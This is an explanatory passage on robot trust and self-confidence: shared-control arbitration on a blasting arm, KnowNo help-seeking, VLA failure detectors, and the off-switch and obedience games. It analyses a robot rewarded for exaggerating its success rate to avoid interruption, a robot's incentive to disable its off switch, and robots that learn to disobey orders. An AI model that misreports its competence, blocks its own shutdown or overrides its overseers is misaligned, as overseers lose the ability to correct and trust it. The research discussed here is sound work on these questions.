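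A shelf robot that can only try or ask has little opportunity to deceive anyone. If its designers also let it send messages, and exaggerating its success rate reduced interruptions, the same reward would favour exaggeration whenever the chance of success was above 4/7, or about 57%, because above that point an attempt that the supervisor allows is worth more than an interrupted one. A penalty for any gap between estimated trust and actual competence would discourage this, and would sometimes require the robot to lower a supervisor's trust. But the penalty would work only if the robot estimated its own competence accurately. A robot that overestimated itself would classify well-founded doubt as under-trust and try to correct it.

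These experiments could not show whether trust would follow a real change in competence, because the researchers kept the machine's basic ability the same in both conditions. A stricter test would make the robot worse at hard objects partway through, without telling anyone, and measure whether its requests for help made supervisors notice the decline or kept their trust too high.

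## A robot arm and a worker who hold the same tool

The shelf robot and its supervisor took turns, so only one moved the arm at a time. When a worker and a robot arm hold the same tool, both can move it at once, so a role arbitration rule has to set how much each contributes from moment to moment.

Abrasive blasting suits this arrangement. The worker aims a jet of grit at a surface to clean it, and the nozzle can push back with up to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of 10 kilograms, for as long as it runs. Engineers at the University of Technology Sydney built ANBOT, short for "Assistance as Needed roBOT", to take most of that force. The worker steers the arm by a handlebar on its end, and a sensor measures how hard and in which direction they push.

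Qiao Wang, Dikai Liu, Marc Carmichael and Chin-Teng Lin presented a role arbitration rule for this arm in *Robot Trust and Self-Confidence Based Role Arbitration Method for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2023). The robot compares its trust in the worker with its own self-confidence, the reverse of the comparison that the plant operators made. The fullest account is Wang's doctoral thesis, *Robot Trust and Self-Confidence Role Arbitration Method for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024).

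### Two earlier rules

Saeidi and Wang (a different Wang) had already used trust and self-confidence to allocate control of mobile robots. Their rule starts from the human's trust in the robot. Wang describes the allocation as "step-like", meaning that control jumps from one party to the other when the comparison of trust and self-confidence crosses a limit. Someone holding the robot by a handlebar would feel each jump as a jolt. Noisy estimates could also make control flip back and forth, because even a tiny change near the limit can transfer control completely.

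The other forerunner is an earlier Sydney thesis, Tran's *Robot Confidence Modeling and Role Change in Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, in which the robot assesses the human. Tran notes that research on safe physical collaboration had considered role changes only from the human's side. In Tran's grit-blasting study, ANBOT scores the worker on the force they apply, the angle of the jet, the steadiness of its path and whether they keep the arm in a pose from which it can move freely. The robot uses these scores to calculate its confidence in the worker, and it takes control away when the level of that confidence and the way it is changing give enough cause for concern. Tran reports that the method correctly identified when the robot should take control.

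Even when the robot has a low opinion of the worker, the expected-value rule for a change of control justifies taking over only if the robot is better than the worker. The robot therefore also needs an estimate of its own competence.

### How the robot scores the worker

Researchers can ask people how much they trust a robot, but a robot has no trust to ask about. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Model of Robot Trust in Human Co-worker for Physical Human-Robot Collaboration*, therefore define it as a running average of the worker's measured performance:

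*T*(*n*) = [*p*(*n*) + *βp*(*n* − 1) + *β*²*p*(*n* − 2) + … + *β*ᴺ*p*(*n* − *N*)] / [1 + *β* + *β*² + … + *β*ᴺ]

Here *p*(*n*) is the worker's performance at time step *n*, on a scale from 0 to 1. The discount *β*, also between 0 and 1, gives older performance less weight, and *N* sets how far back the average goes. In one of Wang's settings, *N* was 125 and the robot took 125 readings a second, so trust depended only on the last second of performance. It could fall and recover far faster than the trust of Lee and Moray's plant operators, which took several trials to recover after a fault.

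Performance combines five scores:

| Score | What the robot computes |
|---|---|
| Safety | How hard the arm would have to brake to avoid hitting an object |
| Singularity | How close the arm is to a pose in which a small movement of the handle requires very fast joint movements |
| Smoothness | How abruptly the acceleration changes |
| Physical | How tired the worker should be, given the force they have applied |
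| Cognitive | How alert the worker should be, given how long they have been in control and how hard the task is |

The formula multiplies the first two scores by a mixture of the other three:

*p* = safety × singularity × [*C* + (1 − *C*) × weighted average of the other three]

A zero for safety or singularity therefore makes performance zero, however smoothly the worker moves. The constant *C* limits the influence of the last three scores, which have no effect if *C* is 1.

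The safety score uses the braking needed to stop just short of an object, which is the speed squared divided by twice the distance. If the worker moves the arm at 20 cm/s towards an object 10 cm away, the arm would have to brake at 20 cm/s². With the thresholds from one of the tests, the score is 1 up to 5 cm/s², about 0.1 at 20 cm/s², and 0 from 25 cm/s². If the worker halves the speed, the required braking drops to 5 cm/s² and the score rises to 1.

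Wang and colleagues call the model objective because it uses sensor readings instead of questionnaires, which is fair for the first three scores. The last two are predictions from general formulas about fatigue and alertness, whose constants differ from person to person, and designers choose all the weights and thresholds. The tests in the 2022 paper, all done by one person, confirmed that the scores rise and fall as intended, but not that a worker with a high score does the job better. The model also measures how the worker handles the arm, not how well they judge what to do, so a sudden swerve lowers the smoothness score even if the worker had a good reason for it.

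### Self-confidence from the worker's agreement

The robot computes its self-confidence, *SC*, with the same kind of discounted average, but of its own performance. It scores that performance by how far the worker's movements agree with its own:

1. At each time step, the robot compares the velocity it would choose with the velocity that the worker's push calls for. If the two point the same way, the disagreement is zero. If they point in opposite ways, the disagreement is the difference between them.
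2. It averages the disagreement over a short period, so that one accidental jerk of the hand has little effect.
3. It gives itself 1 if the average is below a lower threshold and 0 if it is above an upper one. Between the two, the score falls in a straight line.

If the robot's planned velocity is 5 cm/s to the right and the worker pushes left hard enough to move the arm at 3 cm/s, the disagreement is 8 cm/s. If the worker pushes right, even with only enough force for 1 cm/s, the disagreement is zero. A worker who wants the arm to move in the same direction but more slowly therefore counts as agreeing completely.

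The thresholds in the third step determine how hard the worker has to push to take control from the robot. High thresholds make the worker struggle to take over, while low ones let the worker take over through an unintended movement.

### From two scores to a share of control

The robot subtracts one score from the other:

*TSC* = *T* − *SC*

A smooth curve then converts *TSC* into *α*, the robot's share of control, which enters the arm's movement as follows:

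arm velocity = worker's velocity + *α* × robot's velocity

For safety, Wang's design always counts the worker's push in full. Even when *α* is 1 and the robot "leads", the worker can stop the arm by pushing hard enough to cancel the robot's command, which has a speed limit. So the worker can still influence the arm when *α* is wrong, but doing so can take a lot of effort.

The curve has two thresholds. At or below the lower one, *α* is 1, and at or above the upper one, it is 0. With thresholds of −0.5 and 0.5, the values in between are

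*α* = 0.5 − 1.875*TSC* + 5*TSC*³ − 6*TSC*⁵.

Suppose the robot's trust in the worker is 0.7 and its self-confidence is 0.5. Then *TSC* is 0.2, and the robot's share, *α*, is 0.5 − 0.375 + 0.04 − 0.002, or about 0.16. A step at zero would give the robot no share, and a straight line between the thresholds would give it 0.3. If the worker's and robot's commands are both 10 cm/s in the same direction, the arm moves at 11.6 cm/s. If the commands are in opposite directions, it moves in the worker's direction at 8.4 cm/s.

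*TSC* is close to zero and *α* is close to 0.5 both when the worker and the robot are good and when they are both bad, so the difference alone cannot distinguish these cases. Wang divides control in these cases according to how much the worker has agreed with the robot in the past. The upper threshold drifts towards the current value of *SC* at a speed that the designer sets, and the lower threshold stays 1 below it. When the scores are equal, the robot gets most of the control if the worker has gone along with it for a long time, because both thresholds are then high, and the worker gets most of it after continued resistance, which keeps both thresholds low.

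The table compares the robot's share under fixed thresholds with its share after the thresholds have fully caught up with *SC*.

| Trust in worker | Self-confidence | Share, thresholds fixed at ±0.5 | Share, thresholds settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

In the last row, the robot gets half its full share even though its trust in the worker is well above its self-confidence. This is a side effect of now counting self-confidence twice, once in the difference and once in the thresholds. Trust stops mattering if *SC* stays at 0 or 1, because the robot's share then goes to that same value however well or badly the worker performs. Under this rule, the robot defers to the worker much more than under Tran's. A worker who keeps pushing against the robot will get control from it, however little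 the robot trusts them.

In trials on the arm, Wang found that people want control immediately when they disagree with the robot, because otherwise the arm feels uncontrollable, but they dislike it when the robot takes control back abruptly. So *α* can fall at any speed but can rise only gradually. Wang suggests that a full rise from 0 to 1 should take more than 0.48 seconds, the fastest human response time given in the thesis. With a rise time of half a second and 125 steps a second, *α* can grow by at most 0.016 per step.

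"Immediately" applies only to this last stage. The worker has to keep pushing for a moment before *SC* drops and *α* can follow, because self-confidence is an average of a score that itself depends on an average.

### Obstacles that the robot could not see

In the main experiment, participants had to move the arm to follow an on-screen target that travelled round a rectangle at constant speed. Obstacles lay on the first half of the path. The robot had the target's position but not the obstacles' positions, so the human could better judge when to leave the path. A collision counted as a failure.

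Fifteen people took part, ten from the university's Robotics Institute and five from outside. After practising, they did five trials with each of three strategies, in random order. The strategies were "human leads" (*α* always 0), "robot leads" (*α* always 1) and the arbitration rule.

Collisions occurred in 5.3% of trials when the human led, 12.7% with arbitration and 46.5% when the robot led. Neither of the last two percentages corresponds to a whole number of trials out of the 75 that each strategy should have had, so the thesis may omit some trials. The next table compares arbitration with the other two strategies on the force people applied and the arm's average distance from the target.

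| Arbitration compared with | Human leads | Robot leads |
|---|---|---|
| Force, whole path | −44.9% | −40.6% |
| Force, half with obstacles | −44.1% | −51.6% |
| Force, half without obstacles | −45.6% | −10.3% |
| Distance from target, whole path | −18.4% | +10.3% |
| Distance from target, half with obstacles | −9.6% | +4.4% |
| Distance from target, half without obstacles | −39.7% | +38.5% |

Much of the saving in force compared with human control probably comes from having any help at all. On the half without obstacles, where the robot had nothing to get wrong, people needed only slightly more force when the robot led than with arbitration. Arbitration helped more on the other half, where people had to push against the leading robot to get round the obstacles. It cut their effort there by about half because the robot gave way.

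Participants also rated their workload 67.3% lower with arbitration than when they led, and 79.8% lower than when the robot led. They rated the robot-led trials as the most physically demanding, although they had applied more force when they led. Wang suggests that frustration and mental strain made the work feel heavier.

The collisions are less encouraging. The thesis calls the failure rate with arbitration "similar" to the rate when the human led, but it was more than twice as high. The experiment is too small to establish either that the rates are similar or that arbitration increases collisions. Even if all the trials were independent, the figures would be compatible with anything from 2 percentage points fewer collisions with arbitration to 16 points more. Wang attributes the collisions partly to participants not paying full attention and partly to their unfamiliarity with the robot.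 Unfamiliarity should also have affected the human-led trials, because the order was random. Inattention could be a drawback of arbitration if people watch less carefully when the robot does part of the work.

The rule may also have contributed to the collisions. For this experiment, Wang switched off every part of the trust score except safety, and defined safety as staying close to the target. A worker who swerved round an obstacle could therefore lose the robot's trust just as the disagreement lowered its self-confidence. Suppose both scores have been at 0.9 for a long time, so the thresholds are at 0.9 and −0.1. The worker then pushes away from an obstacle, and self-confidence drops to 0.2. If trust stays at 0.9, the robot's share falls to 0.06. But if trust also drops to 0.2, the two scores are equal again, and the record of past agreement keeps the robot's share at 0.99 until the thresholds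 adjust. The thesis does not report how the scores moved before each collision, so this is only a possible explanation.

If the rates are taken at face value, arbitration adds about 7.4 collisions per 100 runs compared with human control, or one every 13 or 14 runs. It is worth using only if the effort saved over that many runs outweighs the harm of one collision. That might be true for a bump against a soft fitting, but hardly for a collision that injures someone. On this evidence, Wang's conclusion that the method achieves "superior combined human-robot performance" holds for effort and for following the target, but not for avoiding obstacles.

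### Sensor noise, fatigue and a jumping target

Wang ran three further experiments, again with 15 participants and the same three strategies, but replaced the obstacles with errors in the robot's view of the target. On the first half of every lap, the robot's reading of the target's position contained a random error that changed each second. On the second half, the reading was correct. The person saw the target correctly throughout. Each experiment involved a different part of the trust score. A trial failed if the arm strayed too far from the target.

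| Experiment | Target | Failure limit | Human leads | Arbitration | Robot leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 7.5 cm/s, one lap | 10 cm | 0% | 0% | 43.75% |
| Physical | 15 cm/s, ten laps | 30 cm | 62.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Cognitive | 2.5 cm/s with random jumps, two laps | 15 cm | 22.2% | 0% | 70% |

The best evidence for arbitration is that it did not fail in any of the three experiments. The human led reliably in the smoothness experiment but wore out in the physical one, where the robot never failed, so a designer choosing one permanent leader would have needed to know the kind of job in advance.

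The exact numbers may be unreliable. None of the failure rates above zero corresponds to a whole number of 75 trials, and the figures for distance from the target contradict each other. In the physical experiment, arbitration reportedly kept the arm closer to the target than the leading robot did over the whole path, but further from it on each half. The force results are more consistent, although the summary at the end of the chapter gives some different figures. According to the detailed results, people applied between 33% and 43% less force with arbitration than when they led. Compared with when the robot led, they applied 8%, 47% and 34% less force in the three experiments.

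These experiments are also a less demanding test of the rule than the one with obstacles. The robot's error pointed in a new random direction every second, so errors partly cancelled out and a short delay in handing over control did little damage. An unseen obstacle stays in place, so a short delay can be enough to cause a collision.

### Whether this is self-confidence

Wang's *SC* measures whether the worker is pushing the same way as the robot, so it is not really the robot's own estimate of its competence. It is in effect the worker's assessment of the robot, which the rule subtracts from the robot's assessment of the worker.

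Wang made this choice because the human has superior cognitive abilities and is probably better placed than the robot to decide who should lead. The robot may go wrong because the worker has changed the plan, sensor errors have built up or something unexpected is in the way, and in all these cases its own calculations may look fine. In the obstacle experiment, a robot that computed its confidence from its own model, like the doughnut truck, would have stayed confident until it hit the first obstacle, because its model contained no obstacles. The push on the handlebar was its only sign that something was wrong. Wang's definition is therefore a practical way to handle a robot whose model is wrong, and it does not require a model of the task's chances of success.

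If the robot's self-confidence (*SC*) depends on what the worker's hand does, the robot's and the worker's estimates are no longer independent, and *SC* adds no information when the worker has missed a hazard. The worker doesn't resist the robot's motion, so *SC* stays high and the robot gets more of the control.

Agreement also depends on who is holding the handle. Wang observed that participants from the Robotics Institute tended to push harder against the robot, while outsiders generally relied on it more. So the same mistake by the robot could lower its self-confidence with an expert but leave it high with a beginner, who is less able to correct the mistake. Fatigue may have a similar effect. In the physical experiment, many tired participants stopped tracking the target and let the robot keep leading, even though its view of the target was faulty for half of each lap. Under the arbitration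 rule, their lack of resistance would count as agreement.

The reverse error is also possible. A worker who keeps pushing the wrong way lowers *SC*, and once the thresholds have settled, the robot's low trust in that worker no longer has any effect. Tran's robot was meant to intervene in this situation.

Since *SC* has so much influence, it is unclear how much the elaborate trust score adds. The experiments compared the full rule only with strategies in which the leader never changed. A simpler rule, with the robot giving way whenever the worker pushed back, regardless of how well the worker was performing, might have done as well. The obstacle experiment could have tested this as a fourth strategy.

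Wang proposes adding the human's trust in the robot and the human's self-confidence to the method, so that all four estimates would influence who leads. A smaller change would be to compute a second kind of robot self-confidence from the robot's own sensors and model, and to use the lower of the two. The worker's push would still alert the robot to obstacles it cannot see, and a slipping joint or a noisy camera could lower the robot's share before the worker felt anything wrong.

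## Language-model robots that ask when they are unsure

The blasting arm detected its mistakes when the worker pushed against it, but a robot that takes instructions in words can ask before it moves. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) proposes a rule called KnowNo for when the robot should ask, and several later systems build on it.

For example, a kitchen robot is told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The metal bowl could start a fire. The robot's planner is a large language model that receives the instruction and a description of the scene as text. It writes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then chooses among the five options, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score.

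The scores may be badly calibrated, so the robot cannot treat them as probabilities of being right. KnowNo instead uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from past examples with known answers. The robot keeps every option that scores at or above the threshold. If exactly one option is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

### Setting the threshold

Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, but nine invented ones are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the model gave the right option these scores, in descending order:

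0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

With *N* examples and an accepted error rate *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. For *ε* = 0.2, that is position 8, so the threshold is 0.30. The table shows this threshold applied to the two bowls when the person means the plastic one. The other three options share the remaining probability.

| Score, plastic bowl | Score, metal bowl | Options kept | What the robot does |
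|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.15 | Plastic | Acts correctly |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | Both | Asks |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | Metal | Acts wrongly, without asking |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | Plastic | Acts correctly |
| 0.69 | 0.31 | Both | Asks |

If the new task comes from the same source as the nine examples, the score of its correct option is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Only the last two places are below the threshold, so the robot has a 20% chance of discarding the correct option. That chance stays the same however bad the scores are, but a poor model leaves more options above the threshold, so the robot asks more often.

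The rule leads to an odd result in the last two rows, where the robot acts on an option that scores 0.50 but asks about one that scores 0.69. This happens because only the second has a competing option above the threshold. The method limits errors over many tasks but does not ensure that the robot asks about the riskiest ones.

### What the guarantee covers

A set of nine examples can be unrepresentative, and about one such set in a hundred would produce a threshold that keeps the right option less than 46% of the time. With 400 examples the risk is much smaller, and Ren and colleagues allow for it by calibrating to a stricter error rate than the one they promise. To be 99% sure of at most 15% errors, they have to aim for about 11%.

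The method then guarantees, with 99% probability over the choice of calibration examples, that the robot completes at least a fraction 1 − *ε* of new tasks. For a task with several steps, the researchers calibrate on the lowest score that a correct option receives at any step, so the guarantee covers the whole task.

The guarantee holds only if new tasks come from the same distribution as the calibration tasks, the text describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out the step it chooses, and the person answers correctly. It is also an average over all tasks, so if one task in ten involves the microwave, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet an 85% target.

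### Success and requests on real robots

In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food by a simulated person's preferences, with a target of 75%. In another, a mobile robot picked up and put away objects in an office kitchen, with a target of 85%. Many instructions were deliberately ambiguous. The comparison method, Simple Set, adds options in order of score until their total passes a set level. The researchers chose that level so that both methods would pick the right plan equally often, so the main difference is the amount of help. Figures are percentages of tasks.

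| Test | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | KnowNo | 76 | 74 | 92 |
| Sorting food | Simple Set | 76 | 72 | 100 |
| Sorting food | No help | 41 | 38 | 0 |
| Kitchen | KnowNo | 87 | 76 | 67 |
| Kitchen | Simple Set | 87 | 75 | 81 |
| Kitchen | No help | 62 | 51 | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan with less help than Simple Set, but it still asked often. In the kitchen, it made about 2.7 requests for each additional right plan. In a test without the physical robot, KnowNo used GPT-3.5 as its language model, which favoured the letters D and E. It chose the right plan just as often but asked for help in 86% of tasks. These models date from 2023, and a better one should need fewer questions to meet the same target, though it would still need to ask about ambiguous instructions.

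In the kitchen, the robot completed 76% of tasks, well below 85%, because it often chose the right step but failed to carry it out. KnowNo mostly measures the robot's confidence that it understands what the person wants, but full self-confidence also includes whether the robot can do it.

Later planners did not close this gap. After seeing KnowNo overstep in one example and ask needlessly in another, Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, have the model write an explanation before it scores the options. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to teams of robots but again assumes they execute their plans without error.

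### Confidence during a movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a written instruction directly into motor commands, usually in short bursts. It has no list of options to show a person, and its errors can build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from an object. By 2025, researchers were trying to measure such models' confidence while the robot moves.

Many VLAs produce movements as tokens, the units in which language models produce text, and give each token a probability. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) averaged these probabilities into a confidence score and tested how well it predicted success for four VLAs on simulated household tasks. For the two models they followed through whole tasks, calibration improved until about halfway and then levelled off or got worse. A robot that has already failed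 its task by knocking over a bottle can still give its next movement a high probability. Averaging the confidence score over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced calibration error by up to about 40%.

In *SAFE*, Gu and colleagues (2025) instead trained a small second network to recognize failure from the VLA's internal activity. They used successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tested the detector on tasks it had not seen. They measured the area under the detection curve, as in the penguin game, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over the simulations, the two versions of the detector scored 81% and 82% on familiar tasks and 77% and 78% on new ones. The best alternative scored 74% on new tasks, and methods based on token probabilities scored between 54% and 62%.

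Gu and colleagues also tested their detector on a real robot arm, using 13 tasks, three of them held out, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs per task. One version of the detector again did best. But in the failures they illustrate, the alarm came after the robot had frozen or the object had slipped from its grip. Such late alarms still count as correct under the area-under-the-curve measure, because it uses the highest score in the whole run. Their conformal threshold limits only false alarms, so it does not guarantee that the detector will catch any given share of failures.

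### Requests before the failure

In *INSIGHT*, Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) tried to get a robot arm to ask for help in time. The arm performed four tasks in a toy kitchen, such as lifting a carrot and putting corn in a pot. Before each burst of movement, a small network used the variation in uncertainty across the tokens to determine whether the arm should proceed or request help. The researchers trained the network on steps that an expert had marked as needing help or not. For comparison, they set conformal thresholds on a single uncertainty score per step, meant to miss at most 20% of the steps that needed help.

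The table covers 160 runs in familiar arrangements and 469 with objects moved, turned or replaced by new ones. The conformal figures are for the entropy threshold. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability.

| Arrangement | Method | Needed requests that were made | Requests that were needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | INSIGHT | 78% | 80% |
| Familiar | Conformal threshold | 82% | 32% |
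| Changed | INSIGHT | 43% | 73% |
| Changed | Conformal threshold | 75% | 45% |

In familiar arrangements, the conformal threshold missed no more than the allowed 20% of steps that needed help, but two out of three requests were unnecessary. In changed arrangements, it missed 25% of such steps. The trained network was much more selective but missed over half of the steps that needed help. Karli and colleagues compared the requests with the expert's labels and did not measure whether a person's answer would have prevented the task from failing.

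Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, judge a detector by whether it raises an alarm by the time the robot fails. Their detector, VLA-TuG, also reads the VLA's internal activity, but they train it only on the part of each failed run before things go wrong. The next table compares VLA-TuG with a version of the detector from *SAFE*. The score is the area under the curve of early detections, for false-alarm rates up to 40%. Random alarms would score roughly 20 or less.

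| Tasks held out | VLA-TuG, familiar | VLA-TuG, new | SAFE, familiar | SAFE, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual tasks, simulated | 67.9 | 40.2 | 64.6 | 40.4 |
| New combinations of known elements, simulated | 67.0 | 47.0 | 64.7 | 41.2 |
| Whole skills, simulated | 67.8 | 39.0 | 62.5 | 30.1 |
| One of eight tasks, real robot | 47.6 | 25.8 | 44.5 | 25.1 |

VLA-TuG has an advantage when a whole skill is new, but both detectors lose much of their value on new tasks, and on the real robot they are then barely better than chance. New tasks are also where VLAs fail most. Gu and colleagues cite success rates of 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones. So the robot's competence and its ability to judge that competence decline together, much as the delivery truck's did when its model was wrong. (The failure times in Podolinsky and colleagues' data also come from a language model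 that watched the videos, so the scores depend on its judgement of when each failure began.)

VLA-TuG is calibrated to meet both a limit on false alarms and a minimum for early detections. If the calibration data cannot support both, it gives no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated test runs, depending on the targets. In the remaining runs, both targets held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40–86% of those remaining runs, compared with at most 21% of runs for the older conformal methods. This comparison somewhat favors VLA-TuG, because its figures exclude the runs without a threshold, while the other methods' figures include them. Withholding a threshold is still useful, because the operator learns before deployment that the detector is not good enough.

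An alarm can also stop the robot mid-movement. In one demonstration, VLA-TuG paused an arm that was about to miss a toy mushroom, an expert program corrected the arm's path, and the VLA then finished the grasp. Podolinsky and colleagues present this as a proof of concept and did not measure how often such corrections work.

Control can shift gradually between a person and a robot. *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control* (2026) describes a system that infers what a person is trying to do from how they move the robot. It sets the robot's share of control based on its confidence in that guess and its confidence that the VLA can do the task. KnowNo considers what the person wants but not whether the robot can do it.

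### The person who answers

KnowNo sets a limit on how often the robot may err and assumes that the person always answers correctly. If people chose the wrong option in 10% of their answers, the share of correct plans in the kitchen test, where the robot asked in 67% of tasks, could fall from 87% to about 80%, below the target. A stricter target would not necessarily help, because the robot would ask more often and people would have more chances to be wrong. If it asked about everything, the share of correct plans would approach 90% instead of 100%. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and suggest including human error in the calibration.

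The expected-value rule for changing control would also account for the stakes and how much a question would burden the person. KnowNo uses the same threshold when the wrong bowl could start a fire as when the choice is between two soft drinks, unless a designer calibrates the two cases separately.

The rule also doesn't account for trust, whereas the shelf robot decided whether to ask a supervisor based on its estimate of that supervisor's trust. Yet trust matters most when the robot keeps a single wrong option and acts without asking. Only someone who is still watching can stop it, and people with high trust in the robot are less likely to be watching.

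Requests for help could also tire people. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming* (2023), participants found a robot helpful and only slightly distracting, but not very comfortable to work with. The experiment varied the timing and content of the robot's questions and the distance from which it asked, but not how often it asked. *VADER* (2024) compares a robot that asks for help with one that never does, and reports that people felt able to help when asked. Some research examines how often virtual assistants and office robots should ask, but tests of KnowNo and the VLA detectors do not appear to measure how the frequency of requests affects the people who answer them.

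False alarms may become a bigger problem as robots improve. Suppose a detector catches 80% of failures early and raises a false alarm in 15% of successful runs. If the robot fails half the time, 84% of its alarms are justified. If it fails in only 5% of runs, that share drops to 22%. The detector is equally good in both cases, but nearly four in five alarms from the better robot are false, and its supervisor could reasonably start to ignore them.

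## A robot that decides whether to let a human switch it off

KnowNo's robot asks which bowl the person means, and a person who sees it pick up the wrong one can still stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can prevent the person from stopping it. This robot is uncertain only about what the human wants, not about its own skill.

The worry behind the model is that a robot with almost any goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked whether this changes if the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human but the robot does not know exactly what that is.

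Suppose a robot is tidying a desk and comes to a stack of papers. Throwing them out is worth +4 to the owner if they are rubbish and −5 if the owner still needs them. The owner knows which is true, but the robot has only a probability. It has three choices:

- **Act:** throw the papers out without giving the owner a chance to stop it.
- **Switch itself off:** this is worth 0.
- **Wait:** announce the plan and let the owner either allow it or switch the robot off.

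### The value of waiting

Let *U* be the value of the action to the owner. Acting is worth the average of *U* under the robot's beliefs, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, an owner who always decides correctly allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when it is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(*U*, 0). Since max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. The owner's decision works like information the robot gets without giving anything up, which cannot make a good decision-maker worse off.

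If the robot estimates a 0.6 probability that the papers are rubbish, acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5 = 0.4. Waiting for the decision of an owner who never makes mistakes has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4.

Now suppose the owner decides wrongly with probability *e*, whether or not the papers are rubbish. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 4 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 5 × *e* = 2.4 − 4.4*e*,

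which is more than 0.4 as long as *e* is below about 0.45. The next table repeats the calculation for other probabilities.

| Probability of +4 | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if *e* is below | Otherwise it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −2.3 | 1.2 − 4.7*e* | 0.26 | Switches itself off |
| 0.60 | 0.4 | 2.4 − 4.4*e* | 0.45 | Acts |
| 0.95 | 3.55 | 3.8 − 4.05*e* | 0.06 | Acts |
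| 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.96 − 4.01*e* | 0.01 | Acts |

Whether the robot allows an intervention depends on its own confidence and its trust in the human. A robot that is 60% sure lets even a rather unreliable owner decide, while one that is 95% sure does so only if the owner errs less than about once in 16 decisions. A completely certain robot acts if there is any chance of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot paired with a fallible human will leave its switch alone only if it has some uncertainty.

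A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that mistakes become rarer as more is at stake. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, they find that waiting beats the better of the other two choices by

*σ*²*D* − |*μ*|*C*.

*C* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *D* is the average rate at which the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value. The first term is what the robot gains because the human's choice depends on whether the action is good. The second term is what the robot would lose if the switch went off at random. One example of a human with little to contribute is a toddler alone in a driverless car. The car already has the right goal, which is to drive safely to preschool, and the toddler could not judge a fault in its driving,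 so it would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

### Too much confidence and too little

The robot makes this choice using its own estimates, which may be wrong. Suppose it estimates the probability of +4 at 0.95 when the correct figure is 0.6, and the owner is wrong 10% of the time. It calculates that acting is worth 3.55 and waiting about 3.40, so it acts. At the correct probability, acting is worth 0.4 and waiting 1.96, so the robot's overconfidence lowers the average payoff by 1.56.

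In the first illustration of the expected-value rule, a person with a sound estimate could make up for an overconfident robot by stepping in. Here, the robot's overconfidence also prevents the person from stepping in.

If the robot instead uses 0.6 when 0.95 is correct, it waits when it should act and loses only about 0.16. But in simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra doubt strengthened the robot's incentive to wait while making it less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, so they advise designers to calibrate its confidence rather than make it as unsure as possible.

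Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, cite a finding by Freedman and Gleave that the main results also require that getting human feedback loses no value. In the desk example with a probability of 0.95, even a perfect owner adds only 0.25 to the value of acting. If interrupting the owner loses more value than that, the robot should act without waiting.

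### When obedience costs value

In the off-switch game, the human decides once. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a robot that receives a series of orders and learns the person's preferences from them. They prove that always obeying is the best policy only if the person never gives a wrong order. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model can do better by sometimes disobeying, because many past orders can reveal that the latest one was a mistake. In their simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. When the simulated person made more mistakes, the robot could eventually gain more by disobeying, but it took longer to learn.

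This changes if the model leaves out something the person cares about. A desk robot whose model includes tidiness but not privacy cannot account for an order to leave a shredder in the middle of the floor, so it may treat this sensible order as a mistake. In the simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too much and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models had irrelevant extra features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than blindly obedient ones. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

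The researchers also propose a test in which the robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks whether its model could have justified each one on its own. If it often could not, the model is probably missing something, and the robot stays obedient. The test helped robots whose models had missing features and did no lasting harm to the others. However, the simulated people made errors according to the formula the robots assumed, and the researchers acknowledge that real people do not.

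### When the robot's beliefs about value are wrong

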